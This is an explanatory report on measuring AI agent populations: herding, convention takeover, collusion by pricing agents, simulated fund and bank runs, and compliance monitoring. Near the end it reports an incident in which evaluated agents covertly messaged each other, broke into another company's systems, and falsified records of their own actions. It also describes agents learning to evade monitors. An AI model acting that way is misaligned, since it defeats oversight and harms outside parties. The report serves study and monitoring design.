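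More capable models were generally less susceptible, and none of the 13 is among the strongest available in late 2026, so current models might herd less on a task this simple. Each population also used only one model, and the agents did not converse and were not rewarded for being right. Copying can help when others know more, but Hashemi and colleagues cite research in which models were easier to mislead than to correct. Peers who agreed on a wrong answer drew models away from right answers more often than peers who agreed on the right answer drew them away from wrong ones. A journal that lets each AI referee see the earlier scores could therefore lose more from wrong early reviews than it gains from right ones.

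### Hubs and committed minorities

In the Music Lab, every agent saw the same counts. In an institution, most agents deal with only some of the others, and a few may deal with very many. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) uses the naming game to study how these patterns of contact affect conventions. In each round, two connected agents each choose one of two words and succeed if they choose the same one. Each agent remembers its last five interactions. The population usually agrees on one word, although nobody asks the agents to reach a shared choice.

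Running a live language model for every choice would have cost too much, so the team used tables of how likely four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, were to choose each word given each possible memory. This let them simulate up to 100,000 agents. They compared a population in which any two agents could meet with three sparser networks, one of which had a few very well-connected agents, or hubs.

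Agents took up to twelve times as long to agree on sparse networks, though Llama agents often departed from this pattern. Occasionally the network's structure also determined the outcome. When 10,000 GPT-4o agents chose between "she" and "he", they always settled on "she" if any agent could meet any other, but on "he" in 95% of runs if each had only four fixed partners. For one pair of words, Llama agents never reached agreement when any agent could meet any other, but always did on the two most even networks. Reshuffling partners before every interaction eliminated this agreement, so it depended on agents repeatedly interacting with the same neighbours.

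The team then tested how large a minority it took to overturn an established convention. They replaced some agents in a population of 10,000 with committed agents that always used the other word, and searched for the smallest share that converted the population in at least half of runs. This critical mass is a kind of stability margin, measured in agents instead of payoffs.

| Position of the committed agents | Median critical mass, network with large hubs | Median critical mass, more even network |
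|---|---|---|
| Best-connected positions | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| Random positions | 16.0% | 12.8% |
| Least-connected positions | 34.9% | 15.4% |

On the network with large hubs, about 260 well-placed agents could do what took 1,600 at random positions. They only had to keep repeating their choice, without hacking or deception. Limiting each operator in a marketplace to 5% of all agents would therefore offer little protection against such a takeover if one operator's agents held the best-connected positions.

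The order of the three positions held in every condition, but the size of the critical mass varied widely. In seven conditions, the convention changed only when every agent was committed. In 15 others, it collapsed without any committed agents, because the models strongly preferred the other word. For most models, populations in which everyone could meet were harder to convert than sparse ones, but the reverse was true for Llama when the convention was already its preferred word. Operators therefore need to test their own agents on their own networks. The experiment was also much simpler than a real market, since agents chose between two words and remembered only five interactions, while breaking a convention in a market may cost money.

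### Whether a group acts as one unit

Agents can also coordinate without exchanging messages or seeing each other's choices. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) proposed a test for whether a population is a collection of individuals or acts as one unit. In the main experiments, ten agents each proposed a whole number, and the sum had to match a hidden target. The agents didn't know the size of their group or what the others had proposed. After each round, they learned only whether the sum was too high or too low. If all ten respond the same way, the sum keeps jumping past the target, so they do better by taking different roles.

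The test uses mutual information, written I(A;B), which measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. Let V be the group's error and Xₖ the guess of agent k, adjusted for the target. One version of the score is

I(V now; V next) − Σ I(Xₖ now; V next).

A positive score means that the group's present error predicts its next error better than all the separate predictions from individual agents added together. The extra information is called synergy. Suppose two agents each toss a coin and a light comes on if the coins match. An observer must see both coins to predict the light better than chance. The score can miss real synergy because it subtracts shared information once for each agent that has it.

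Riedl compared the results with data shuffled in two ways. One shuffle mixed up which agent made which guess, and the other shifted the agents' guesses in time relative to each other. Synergy that disappeared under both shuffles would depend on stable roles and on agents adjusting to each other in step.

Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents under each of three sets of instructions. Groups showed some synergy on average under all three. Giving the agents personas made their roles more distinct. The joint behaviour of three agents reliably predicted the group's next error only when Riedl also told the agents to think about what others might do. A single sentence in the prompt was enough to change how the group behaved, and a message log could not have revealed the change because the agents exchanged no messages.

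The test has a serious weakness for monitoring. Only about 3.5% of individual experiments were significant at the 5% level, fewer than chance alone would produce. The strong evidence comes from pooling hundreds of groups, but an operator usually has only one population and perhaps a short record of it.

A group of agents can also act as a unit without doing its job well. Success rates didn't differ significantly between the three sets of instructions. Neither synergy nor overlap between agents predicted success on its own, although groups with both did better. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) notes that human groups likewise need both shared aims and different contributions. A well-run team and a cartel could both produce a high score, which gives an exchange further reason to be careful with one. Thinking about others doesn't always help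 either. Agents built on the reasoning model Qwen3 sometimes got stuck in endless loops while trying to work out what the rest of the group would do.

### What an operator could measure

An operator can estimate the branching ratio roughly from a simple count of events. *Branching ratio approximation for the self-exciting Hawkes process* (2014) uses the fact that triggered events come in clusters, which makes the count vary more from one period to the next. For long periods, the variance divided by the mean approaches 1/(1−n)², so

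n ≈ 1 − √(mean/variance).

If an approvals office receives 100 resubmissions an hour on average, with a variance of 400, the estimate is 0.5. Short periods give estimates that are too low because they split clusters.

The formula gives values that are too high when the environment changes. Suppose no resubmission triggers another, but half the hours are quiet, averaging 50 resubmissions, and half are busy, averaging 150. The mean is still 100, but the variance is 2,600, and the formula gives 0.80 when the true value is 0. Comparing busy hours only with other busy hours would remove most of this error.

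Operators with good logs can do better by recording which message or event each agent was responding to. They can then count how many further events each event triggered, and trace every chain back to its start to get the cascade size. Reporting the largest cascades as well as the average is useful, since most cascades will be tiny even when n is high. The logs can mislead, because an agent that read a warning before selling might have sold anyway.

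Influence concentration measures how far a few agents drive the outcome. Tang, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems*, measured it in simulations of an economy, a financial market and a social network, with 10 to 20 agents each. After an extreme event, they reran the simulation many times, replacing different combinations of actions with safe ones. An action's score, called its Shapley value, is the average difference it made to the risk. They added up each agent's scores and calculated the Gini coefficient of the sizes of these totals.

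The coefficients averaged between 0.33 and 0.61, and Tang and colleagues conclude that a small subset of agents typically drives extreme events. That conclusion seems too strong, because the coefficient would be 0.4 even if six of ten agents contributed equally and the other four contributed nothing. There is better evidence that a few actions matter. In the simulated financial market, replacing the ten most dangerous actions reduced the measured risk by 51–78%, depending on the model. The method needs a simulation that an operator can rerun thousands of times. For a live system, the operator can instead count how many others see or respond to each agent, which is cruder but identifies the hubs.

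The most informative test is probably to compare results when agents can see each other's choices with results when they can't. A journal could randomly assign manuscripts to two groups of AI referees and show earlier scores to only one group. It could then compare the average scores and, for manuscripts with known flaws, the share of flaws each group caught. Having several separate groups review the same manuscripts would also show how much the outcome depends on who reviewed first. If hiding the scores makes little difference but the referees still miss the same flaws, the cause is more likely a common shock than herding.

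## Whether a market still does its job

A market can serve its users badly even if its agents never herd or fail together. Sellers might overcharge for years, or share prices might have little to do with how companies are doing. To tell whether a market still works, an observer has to measure what it does for the people who depend on it.

### Four functions and their indicators

Buyers and sellers rely on a market for at least four things: prices that show what things are worth, someone to trade with when they need to, competition that keeps prices close to costs, and settlement (the exchange of money for goods after a deal). The table gives one indicator for each function and one way the function can fail while prices stay stable.

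| Function | Indicator | How it can fail while prices stay calm |
|---|---|---|
| Informative prices | How well differences between companies' share prices predict later differences in their profits | Traders copy yesterday's price and ignore the news |
| Available trading partners | Loss, relative to the quoted price, from selling a large fixed amount within a minute | Hardly anyone trades, so the quoted price doesn't move |
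| Competition | Profit-gain index, a scale from competition to monopoly | Sellers all keep to the same high price |
| Reliable settlement | Share of trades, by value, in which both sides deliver on time | Sellers take the money and deliver late or never |

The risk of a crash can also grow while prices are calm, as in Meng and Chen's simulation. But a sharp price movement can be a sign that the market is working. If a company's main drug fails its trial, the share price ought to drop within minutes.

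It takes years to learn whether share prices predicted profits. An exchange can measure the cost of a quick sale every minute, but a low cost on a quiet day is weak evidence that buyers would still be there in a panic. A daily average would also obscure an event as brief as the 2010 Flash Crash. Averaging all four indicators into one score would be a mistake, because a good result on prompt settlement could hide the harm a cartel does to customers.

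### The profit-gain index

Most of the evidence on AI agents concerns competition. The profit-gain index compares the sellers' profit with two benchmarks:

(observed profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit).

Competitive profit is what the sellers would earn if each simply tried to outdo the others in every round. Monopoly profit is what they would earn if one owner set all their prices. Suppose the observed profit is 17, the competitive profit 10 and the monopoly profit 20. The index is (17−10)/(20−10) = 0.7, so the sellers have made 70% of the extra profit they could gain by not competing. A value of 0 means full competition, and a price war can push the index below 0.

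Both benchmarks depend on costs and demand, which outsiders rarely know. If the true competitive profit in this example were 14, the index would be 3/6 = 0.5. Researchers who build a simulated market choose its costs and demand, so they can calculate the index exactly. This is one reason most of the evidence comes from simulations.

Emilio Calvano and three colleagues published the best-known experiment in 2020. They used Q-learning, in which an algorithm estimates the reward from each action in each situation and updates its estimate after every result. The algorithms set prices repeatedly in a simulated market and couldn't communicate, but they consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price. If one cut its price, the others cut theirs for a while, then gradually returned to the high price. Nobody programmed them to punish price cuts, but the logic is the same as in the trading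 game used earlier to define the stability margin.

*Institutional AI* (2026), which tests rules against collusion, traces research on automated pricing to the online commerce of the late 1990s and reports that the stability of high prices depends on timing and on what sellers can observe. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) notes that Q-learning sellers often need long training and that competitors may be able to exploit them. This raised a practical objection to the early results, since a company would be unlikely to let an algorithm lose money for a hundred thousand rounds while it learned to collude. Agents built on language models avoid this problem because they can follow a written instruction from the first round.

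### Pricing agents built on language models

The recent evidence is mixed, and the details of how a company sets up its agent seem to matter a lot. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) cite an experiment by Fish and colleagues in which language-model sellers of somewhat different products kept prices above the competitive level. Bichler and colleagues then tested a more competitive market, where sellers offer identical goods and the cheapest takes every sale. Undercutting a rival by a penny is extremely profitable in such a market, so theory predicts that prices fall almost to cost.

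Bichler and colleagues first tested seven standard learning algorithms in all 28 possible pairings, including each algorithm against a copy of itself. After ten million rounds, prices in 25 of the pairings were close to the competitive price. The clearest exception was when both sellers used UCB, an algorithm that favours options that might still turn out to be the best. They kept the price 93% of the way from cost to the highest price allowed. Whether sellers overcharge in such a market can therefore depend on which learning algorithms they use.

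The results for language models varied with the setup. In one design, each agent saw the raw record of past prices, including its rival's, and named a single price every round. Two such agents could keep prices high even when they sold identical goods. In another, each agent received a summary of past results, assigned probabilities to possible prices, and revised them only every 25 or 50 rounds. Two of these agents moved towards the competitive price. Bichler and colleagues conclude that an audit of pricing agents has to cover more than the prompt and the underlying model.

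Bichler and colleagues also paired agents of different designs. In one pairing, an agent that could see its rival's prices set a high price. The rival, which could not see the first agent's prices, learned to charge slightly less and take the customers. The first agent then briefly cut its price to win some sales before raising it again. They call this pattern "anchor-and-harvest". One seller regularly undercuts the other, as in a competitive market, but such patterns can keep both sellers' prices above cost.

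*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) objects that existing studies typically use identical or nearly identical agents in very simple markets, while real companies use different models, private prompts and different information. Bichler and colleagues partly answer this objection with mixed markets, in which variety among the agents did not always restore competition. But a market of two sellers with fixed costs is still very different from one with hundreds of sellers and new ones arriving each week.

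Sellers can also avoid competing without agreeing on a price. *Institutional AI* describes a 2024 experiment in which language-model firms with lasting memories divided the products between them without communicating directly. Comparing prices for the same product would not reveal this, because each product would have only one main seller, but the profit-gain index would still rise.

### Collusion or a shared cost

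If ten online shops raise the price of a kettle from $40 to $46 in the same week, they may be colluding, or their common supplier may have raised its price by $6. The margin, which is the price minus the cost, helps distinguish the two. If the cost rose from $30 to $36, the margin is still $10. If the cost stayed at $30, the margin has grown to $16, and the supplier's price does not explain the increase.

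The shops' margin can grow without collusion if demand rises, or if they all use a pricing model that overestimates what customers will pay. In the second case, the shops are making the same error rather than responding to each other. The margin can also stay steady under collusion, if the shops were colluding all along.

Changes that affect only one seller are more informative. Suppose one shop finds a cheaper supplier. In a competitive market, it has good reason to cut its price and win customers. If it keeps the old price and its agent's records show that the agent expected retaliation, a shared cost can't explain the unchanged price.

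An investigator could also copy the agents into a test market where costs and demand stay constant, force one agent to cut its price, and watch the others. Matching the cut wouldn't be suspicious, because competitors do that too. A return to the old high price would be much stronger evidence of collusion, and Calvano and colleagues found this pattern.

Another test is to hide the agents' prices from each other. If the high prices then disappear, the agents were probably relying on watching each other. If they persist, the cause may be a shared bias, but the agents may also be inferring each other's prices from their own sales, as in anchor-and-harvest. Prices in such a market rise and fall repeatedly, so an investigator should average the margins over many rounds instead of looking for a single fixed price.

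Even strong results might not establish an offence. Bichler and colleagues avoid calling their findings "collusion" because the term has a specific meaning in competition law. Customers pay too much whether or not anyone has broken the law, so a regulator could use the index to decide which markets to investigate and leave the legal question for later.

### A run on a simulated fund

High prices harm customers gradually, but a run can empty a fund within a day. *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, tested whether AI investors would cause a run.

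Fifty investors each own one share of a fund. Thirty of them decide whether to redeem, which means to take their money out now, or to stay until the fund's investments pay off. Anyone who redeems gets 1 for certain. To pay it, the fund has to sell assets worth 1.25, because selling quickly is costly, and the investors who stay bear the loss. The strength of the fund's investments, θ, is a number between 0.4 and 1 in the experiment. If W investors redeem, each investor who stays receives

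2θ · (50 − 1.25W)/(50 − W).

At θ = 0.6, staying pays 1.2 if nobody redeems but only 0.79 if the other 29 active investors all do. The break-even point is 20 redemptions. An investor's best choice therefore depends on what the others will do, and in theory either everybody stays or all thirty redeem. Whatever the others do, redeeming is better below θ = 0.5 and staying is better above about 0.76.

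One group of investors consisted of Q-learning algorithms, which started with no knowledge of the game and learned over 500,000 rounds. The other group ran on DeepSeek's R1, a language model that reasons before answering. Each of these thirty investors read a description of the game in a separate session and decided once.

Anand and colleagues also tried a version with default risk, in which θ is the probability that the fund earns its return. If it doesn't, investors who stayed get nothing. The average payoff from staying is unchanged, so investors who care only about that average should behave the same.

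| Strength θ | Q-learners, no default risk | Q-learners, default risk | Language models, either version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | All redeem | All redeem | All redeem |
| 0.5 to 0.76 | All redeem below about 0.56, none above | Most redeem, and the share tends to rise with training | Some redeem, fewer as θ rises |
| Above 0.76 | None redeem | Most redeem, unless θ is 1 | None redeem |

In the later summary *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), Anand and colleagues emphasise that the Q-learners all redeem even when the fund is strong. Without default risk, however, the Q-learners stayed invested in strong funds and coordinated better than the language models.

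Anand and colleagues explain the runs by the "hot stove effect", named after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a cold one either. At θ = 0.8, staying pays 1.6 on average if nobody redeems. Each default cuts a Q-learner's estimate of that payoff by 10%, so five in a row would lower it to 0.94. This is less than the certain 1 from redeeming, so the investor starts to redeem. It then rarely finds out what staying would have paid, so the mistake persists. The chance of a streak of five defaults starting in any given round is about 1 in 3,000, but training is long enough for such streaks to occur. Each investor who redeems also makes staying less profitable for the rest.

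The language models instead disagreed about what the other investors would do, although all thirty had the same model and the same prompt. Anand and colleagues used another model to sort the investors' written reasoning by what each expected of the others. At θ = 0.55, investors who expected the others to settle on the better outcome stayed, while those who expected caution, assumed even odds or planned for the worst redeemed. Their arithmetic was sound. In the version with default risk, their average estimate of the break-even number of redemptions was 13.6, and the correct figure was 13.3. Written reasoning doesn't always reflect what drives a model's answer, so this explanation is less certain than the redemption rates.

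Thirty copies of one model with identical instructions split into some that stayed and some that ran, because tiny numerical differences between sessions sent their reasoning in different directions. This is a useful counterexample for anyone measuring supplier concentration.

The investors' beliefs became more alike when each received its own slightly inaccurate reading of θ. Each then reasoned that the others would redeem if their readings fell below some threshold. At θ = 0.55, sixteen redeemed and fourteen stayed, this time because their readings differed. Such behaviour is easier to predict. Q-learners with inaccurate readings redeemed more than theory predicts, though many still stayed.

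### From the game to real funds

The game can show that a mechanism is possible and which features trigger it. Because both types of investor faced the same payoffs, the difference in their behaviour must come from how they make decisions. But the game can't show how often real funds would suffer runs. A trading firm might train its algorithm on past data that include what staying invested would have paid, which would weaken the hot stove effect. Real investors act at different times and may see others leaving, and fund managers can hold spare cash or restrict withdrawals. The language-model results also come from only one model, which is no longer among the strongest.

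The game also leaves out the harm a run can do to borrowers. In *A Policymaker's View Of Financial Stability*, the Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook (2025) describes one way the failure of the investment bank Lehman Brothers in September 2008 led to job losses in Michigan, where unemployment passed 14% in 2009. A money market fund could no longer pay investors the full dollar per share they expected, and they ran. Such funds then bought less of the short-term debt that car finance companies relied on, and credit for car buyers became scarce. The 2008 run damaged borrowers too, but in the game θ stays the same however many investors leave, so a real run may be more harmful than the simulated one.

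A fund manager could still use the game as a test by putting in the fund's own liquidation costs and withdrawal rules, running the agents that the fund's customers use, and recording the share of agents that redeem when the fund is sound. Anand and colleagues measure fragility with a similar average. With language models, this average rose as the assets became harder to sell, as theory predicts.

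### Deposits that agents can move

Michael Barr, another Federal Reserve governor, raised the same concern about banks in a speech in Milan on 16 November 2026. Infobae's *Grandes bancos detectaron asistentes de IA que intentan operar en cuentas* (2026) reports that, until now, customers have had to order each transfer themselves. An AI agent could detect that another bank pays more interest, or that a bank looks unstable, and move the money immediately. If many customers used similar agents, Barr said, a run could unfold within minutes, before the bank could raise cash or a regulator could step in.

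The collapse of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023 is a partial precedent for a bank run by AI agents. Mobile banking and social media sped up the withdrawals, according to BTC-ECHO's *Bankansturm in Minuten?*, but people still had to read the news and decide. Agents would remove that delay. They could also drain a bank that nobody is worried about if enough of them moved deposits to a better interest rate at once.

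Barr was describing a possibility, and he was speaking for himself, not for the Federal Reserve. But he said large banks had already found agents trying to act in customers' accounts, with no way for the banks to verify that the customers had agreed. According to Infobae, he named no banks and gave no figures, so it's unclear how common this is.

A bank could run out of cash if AI agents move deposits faster than it can raise money. A useful indicator of this risk is the amount that agents can move without asking the customer, compared with the cash the bank can raise in the same time. Quarterly deposit totals would not reveal it. Suppose a bank has $10 billion in deposits and can raise $1.5 billion within an hour. If agents have authority over $2 billion, the bank could run out of cash if slightly more than three-quarters of that money left in the hour. If one popular agent controls $1.6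 billion of it, a single bad update to that agent could cause such an outflow.

The bank would also need to record outflows by the minute and whether a person or an agent ordered each transfer. It could then use ordinary rate changes as small tests. When a competitor raises its rate by a quarter of a percentage point, the bank can measure how much money agents move in the next ten minutes and how many of them move together. Customers who use agents may already be more sensitive to interest rates, so comparing the same customers before and after they adopt an agent would be fairer than comparing them with customers who don't use one. These tests don't directly measure how agents would react to a rumour that the bank is failing, and simulation is probably the only safe way to test that.

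The bank can produce all of these figures only if it can recognise agents. An agent that logs in with a customer's password looks like the customer. Barr called for strict authentication and explicit consent to each action to protect against fraud, and the bank would also need something similar to measure its exposure to agents.

### How agents may improve markets

Agents may also make markets work better. EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026) reports that Barr also expects AI to improve efficiency and access to financial services. The experiments above provide some evidence for this. In Bichler and colleagues' markets, ordinary learning algorithms with limited information could take millions of rounds to approach the competitive price. Language-model agents that worked from summaries undercut these algorithms, which lowered prices sooner and earned the agents more.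 In the fund game, language models stayed in strong funds despite default risk, while most of the Q-learners ran. Replacing simple learning algorithms with language models could therefore make some runs less likely.

The best evidence on liquidity comes from older trading software. *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld, 2011) studied the New York Stock Exchange's move to automatic quotes in 2003, which made algorithmic trading easier. Trading became cheaper, mainly in large companies' shares, and quoted prices became more informative. Speed limits failed in Meng and Chen's simulation, which also suggests that fast AI traders can be useful. But findings about simple trading programs may not carry over well to language-model agents, and Barr said that generative AI isn't yet widely used for autonomous trading, so there is little direct evidence of benefit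 or harm.

The case that AI agents improve search rests mostly on arithmetic so far. Suppose twenty sellers' prices are spread evenly at random between $80 and $120. A person who checks three of them will pay about $90 on average, while an agent that checks all twenty will pay about $82. Sellers also have more reason to cut prices if every buyer will notice. But sellers can also adapt to the agents. *Institutional AI* cites work by Affonso (2026) in which platforms and sellers separately learned to exploit the biases of AI shopping agents, leaving customers worse off even though no one had made an agreement.

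The benefits may also go mainly to those with the best agents. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) expects agents to negotiate far faster than people can, and warns that those with the most computing power and information could gain a larger advantage than in today's markets. An average price would hide this, so a marketplace could compare what customers using a leading agent, a basic one or none pay for the same item at the same time.

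## Whether the rules are followed and enforced

A marketplace's rules protect its customers only if sellers follow them and someone enforces them when they don't. An observer can read the written rules but has to work out the rules in use from what people and agents do.

### How practice departs from the rule book

Suppose a company requires three quotes for every large purchase. A buyer who has already chosen a supplier can ask two others for quotes and ignore them. The file will look complete even though the suppliers never competed.

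Sociologists use the term "decoupling" for when an organisation keeps formal procedures on paper but lets staff work differently. Törnberg traces the idea to a 1977 article by John Meyer and Brian Rowan, who argued that organisations often adopt formal procedures because outsiders expect to see them. An organisation can then decouple if the procedures get in the way of the work.

AI agents make decoupling easier, because an agent can produce three quotes and a written justification in seconds. They can also cause the opposite problem. Staff at a public office may have sensibly ignored an outdated requirement for years, and an agent given only the manual would start enforcing it. A gap between rules and practice isn't always a fault, so an auditor has to check the effect of each departure.

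### Ostrom's design principles

Some of the best evidence on which rules people keep comes from fisheries, forests, pastures and irrigation systems. These are common-pool resources, meaning that it is hard to keep users out and whatever one user takes is unavailable to the rest. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that had long managed such resources themselves. Until the 1980s, many scholars had assumed that users could not organise themselves to do this, and recommended government or private ownership. The communities had no specific rules in common, but in 1990 Ostrom proposed eight general principles that seemed to characterise the lasting ones.

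Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, tested the principles against 91 later studies. They split three of the principles in two, which gives eleven conditions. For 77 cases from the detailed studies, they recorded which conditions each community met and whether it had managed its resource successfully.

| Condition | Successes where it was present | Successes where it was absent |
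|---|---|---|
| 1a. Clear who may use the resource | 31 of 39 | 2 of 24 |
| 1b. Clear limits of the resource itself | 22 of 31 | 4 of 11 |
| 2a. Rules fit local conditions | 20 of 25 | 0 of 5 |
| 2b. Users' benefits match their contributions | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 |
| 3. Most users can help change the rules | 20 of 27 | 6 of 22 |
| 4a. Monitors check users and the resource | 32 of 42 | 3 of 21 |
| 4b. Monitors are users or answer to them | 27 of 28 | 2 of 10 |
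| 5. Penalties rise with the offence | 13 of 20 | 4 of 16 |
| 6. Cheap, quick ways to settle disputes | 26 of 34 | 2 of 8 |
| 7. Government accepts users' right to organise | 28 of 41 | 3 of 10 |
| 8. Governance in several nested layers | 27 of 40 | 4 of 11 |

Every condition was associated with success, though the evidence for nested layers just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The clearest contrast is between monitors who answer to users and monitors who don't. Cox and colleagues describe two forests in Nepal with hired guards. In one, the users paid and supervised the guards. In the other, the local authorities paid them, users had no say, and by the end of the study people were taking too much timber.

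These counts are weaker evidence than they look. Cox and colleagues left a condition blank when a study didn't mention it, so each row covers only 22 to 63 of the 77 cases, and researchers may be more likely to mention a condition that supports their explanation. The direction of cause is also uncertain. One statistical study in India found better forests where communities had hired guards for longer, but another, of 95 Indian forests, found worse forests where there were guards, apparently because villagers hired them once the forest was in trouble. The number of monitors is therefore a poor indicator by itself, since it may rise because enforcement is stronger or because there is more rule-breaking to deal with.

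Critics have mostly objected on theoretical grounds, for instance that fixed boundaries don't suit herders who negotiate access as they go. *Design principles in commons science* (Cox and colleagues, 2016) answered another critic's attack on the review. *Generalizing the Core Design Principles* (Wilson, Ostrom and Cox, 2013) applied the principles to three educational programmes and two neighbourhood groups. Groups that followed the principles more closely performed better, but explaining all the differences required additional principles. This is some reason to expect the principles to work outside farming and fishing, though five cases are too few to establish this.

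### Six measures of compliance

Several of Ostrom's principles suggest something an institution with AI agents could count.

| Measure | How to calculate it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Violation rate | Share of randomly chosen actions that turn out, on full investigation, to break a rule | The investigators may miss violations too |
| Chance of detection | Share of deliberately planted violations that monitors catch | Planted violations may be easier to spot than real ones |
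| Consistency of sanctions | Share of closely matched violations that receive the same penalty | Penalties can be consistently wrong |
| Cost of settling disputes | Time and money from complaint to decision, relative to the sum at stake | The figure leaves out people who gave up |
| Persistence of identity | Share of excluded operators who stay out, instead of returning under new names | Operators may return without anyone noticing |
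| Gap between written and actual procedure | Share of finished cases that skip a required step or take steps out of order | An agent can log a step it never properly carried out |

Penalties often exist only on paper, so consistent enforcement needs to be checked in practice. Cox and colleagues cite three forest communities in the Indian state of Maharashtra that all had a formal scale of rising penalties. Only one applied it strictly, and it was the only one that managed its forest successfully.

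An enforcement body can also reach a verdict in every case and still punish the wrong people. In *Where Reliability Lives*, Marsden, Collecutt and Marsden (2026) simulated a mining settlement where saboteurs secretly cut the supports of mine faces at night. The faces collapsed days later, and a tribunal had to decide why. The simulation was run with the same simple agents in two versions, only one of which kept a record on each warning sign of the reading it had replaced. In that version, an alarm that had jumped overnight prompted a closer look.

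| Verdicts on 107 sabotaged faces | Without the record | With the record |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly identified sabotage | 35 | 75 |
| Blamed an innocent agent | 44 | 4 |
| Left the collapse unexplained | 28 | 28 |

Tracking only the tribunal's unsolved cases would have shown no difference between the two versions. Marsden and colleagues found the difference because they knew who had done what. A real institution could get the same information by planting cases with known culprits.

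### When recorded violations fall

The number of recorded violations is roughly the number that happened multiplied by the chance of detecting each one. Suppose a marketplace handles 10,000 deals a month. In January, 4% of deals break a rule and the monitors catch half of them, so they record 200 violations. By June, sellers' agents have learned what the monitors look for. Now 6% of deals break a rule, but the monitors catch only a fifth of them, so they record 120. Recorded violations have fallen by 40% even though actual violations have risen by half, from 400 to 600.

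Planted violations can help correct the recorded count for violations that monitors miss. If the monitors catch 20 of 100 planted violations, the chance of detection is about 20%, so 120 recorded violations imply about 600 real ones. With only 100 planted violations, the real number could plausibly be anywhere from about 430 to 1,000.

An operator who can't plant violations can estimate the total number by comparing two monitors. Suppose one catches 60 violations and the other catches 40, with 12 in common. The second monitor caught 12 of the first one's 60, or 20%. If it catches 20% of all violations, its 40 imply a total of 200. But this assumes that the monitors make independent mistakes. If both run on the same model and tend to catch the same violations, they might have 30 in common, and the estimate would drop to 80 even though the actual number of violations was the same.

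During the July 2026 evaluation at OpenAI, agents that were supposed to work alone coordinated and broke into another company's systems. This was partly a failure of detection. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents had been leaving each other messages since May. One team noticed some of this late that month, but the people who responded to a related outage in July didn't grasp its significance. Their repairs happened to erase the messages, the evaluations resumed, and within days the agents had found another way to communicate. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company learned of the intrusion only a week after it happened. A count of known intrusions would have missed it during that week.

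Afterwards, OpenAI used what it had learned to improve its monitors and reviewed old records. It found that unauthorised communication had been rising during an earlier training run. A chart of violations by date of discovery would have shown a sudden jump after the incident, even though much of the behaviour was months old.

The agents had also developed their own rules in use. When one asked the rest to hold off while it prepared a step, others reasoned that they ought to respect the request. They did not always comply, and one agent complained that others had ignored its requests to pause. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, summarises an outside inquiry by the research groups METR and Redwood Research into one week of this activity. Some agents tried to falsify the records of their own actions. More than 7% of the transcripts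 contained deliberately false output, though the examples the investigators saw were tests that were easy to notice. The inquiry did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, but its findings are a reason for caution when measuring compliance from logs that agents may be able to change.

### Who stands behind an agent

A penalty deters an operator only if it still applies when the operator switches to another agent. Penalties might not have carried over on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in early 2026. One person could register many agents there, so the number of registered agents was a poor guide to the number of identifiable owners.

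Suppose a platform has 100,000 agents and 2,000 identified owners, an average of 50 agents per owner. Banning one agent removes 2% of an average owner's capacity. In the trading game used earlier to define the stability margin, a loss that small would hardly deter anyone from cheating. Banning the owner would remove all of that capacity. The platform should therefore report the number of identified owners alongside the number of agents, and the share of activity that comes from agents with no identified owner. The average can also mislead, since one owner might run half of the agents.

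### A written ban compared with enforced rules

*Institutional AI* compared a written rule with an enforced one in a simulated Cournot market, where firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Two firms, each run by a language model, made two products. They could collude without communicating by each specialising in a different product.

The first of three conditions had no rules against this. In the second, each firm's prompt included a ban on collusion, market division and holding back output, and a warning that its decisions might be monitored. The third added enforcement by a program that checked the public production figures for suspicious patterns, including heavy specialisation and one firm dominating a product. The program could issue a warning, then fine a firm 35%, 75% or 100% of its profit, and finally suspend it from the market. A firm regained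 good standing by making both products again. Every round, each firm saw its own status and its rival's.

Three set-ups used the same model for both firms (GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast or Gemini 2.5 Flash), and three paired different models. Each condition had 90 runs. The researchers scored collusion from 0 to 4, by how far specialisation and concentration exceeded the levels expected from firms that don't collude.

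| Result | No rules | Written ban | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean collusion score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44% | 6% |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

Enforcement lowered the mean score in all six set-ups. The written ban had no reliable effect, lowering Grok-4 Fast's score from 3.20 to 2.40 but raising GPT-5 Mini's from 2.93 to 3.60.

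The main weakness is that the score depends on specialisation and concentration, which also triggered fines. Firms could have learned to make a little of both products while still holding back output. *Institutional AI* acknowledges that agents may game fixed thresholds. The 16% fall in profit suggests some of the improvement was real, but the fines may account for part of the fall. The prices customers paid would be a better test.

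The experiment also can't separate the effect of the fines from that of the notices, which reminded firms of the rules every round and told them how to recover. A fourth condition with notices but no fines would have separated the two. The threat of punishment alone didn't stop firms from breaking the rules. The program took action in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions. Real regulators rarely see every firm's output each round, so they could expect a smaller effect from the same penalties.

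### Conventions that nobody wrote

Agents can also settle on rules without anyone writing or enforcing them. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had agents play the naming game described earlier, but with letters instead of words and a randomly chosen partner each time. The agents didn't know they belonged to a larger group, but populations of 24, choosing from ten letters, still agreed on a single one. Three of the four models tested did so within about 15 rounds.

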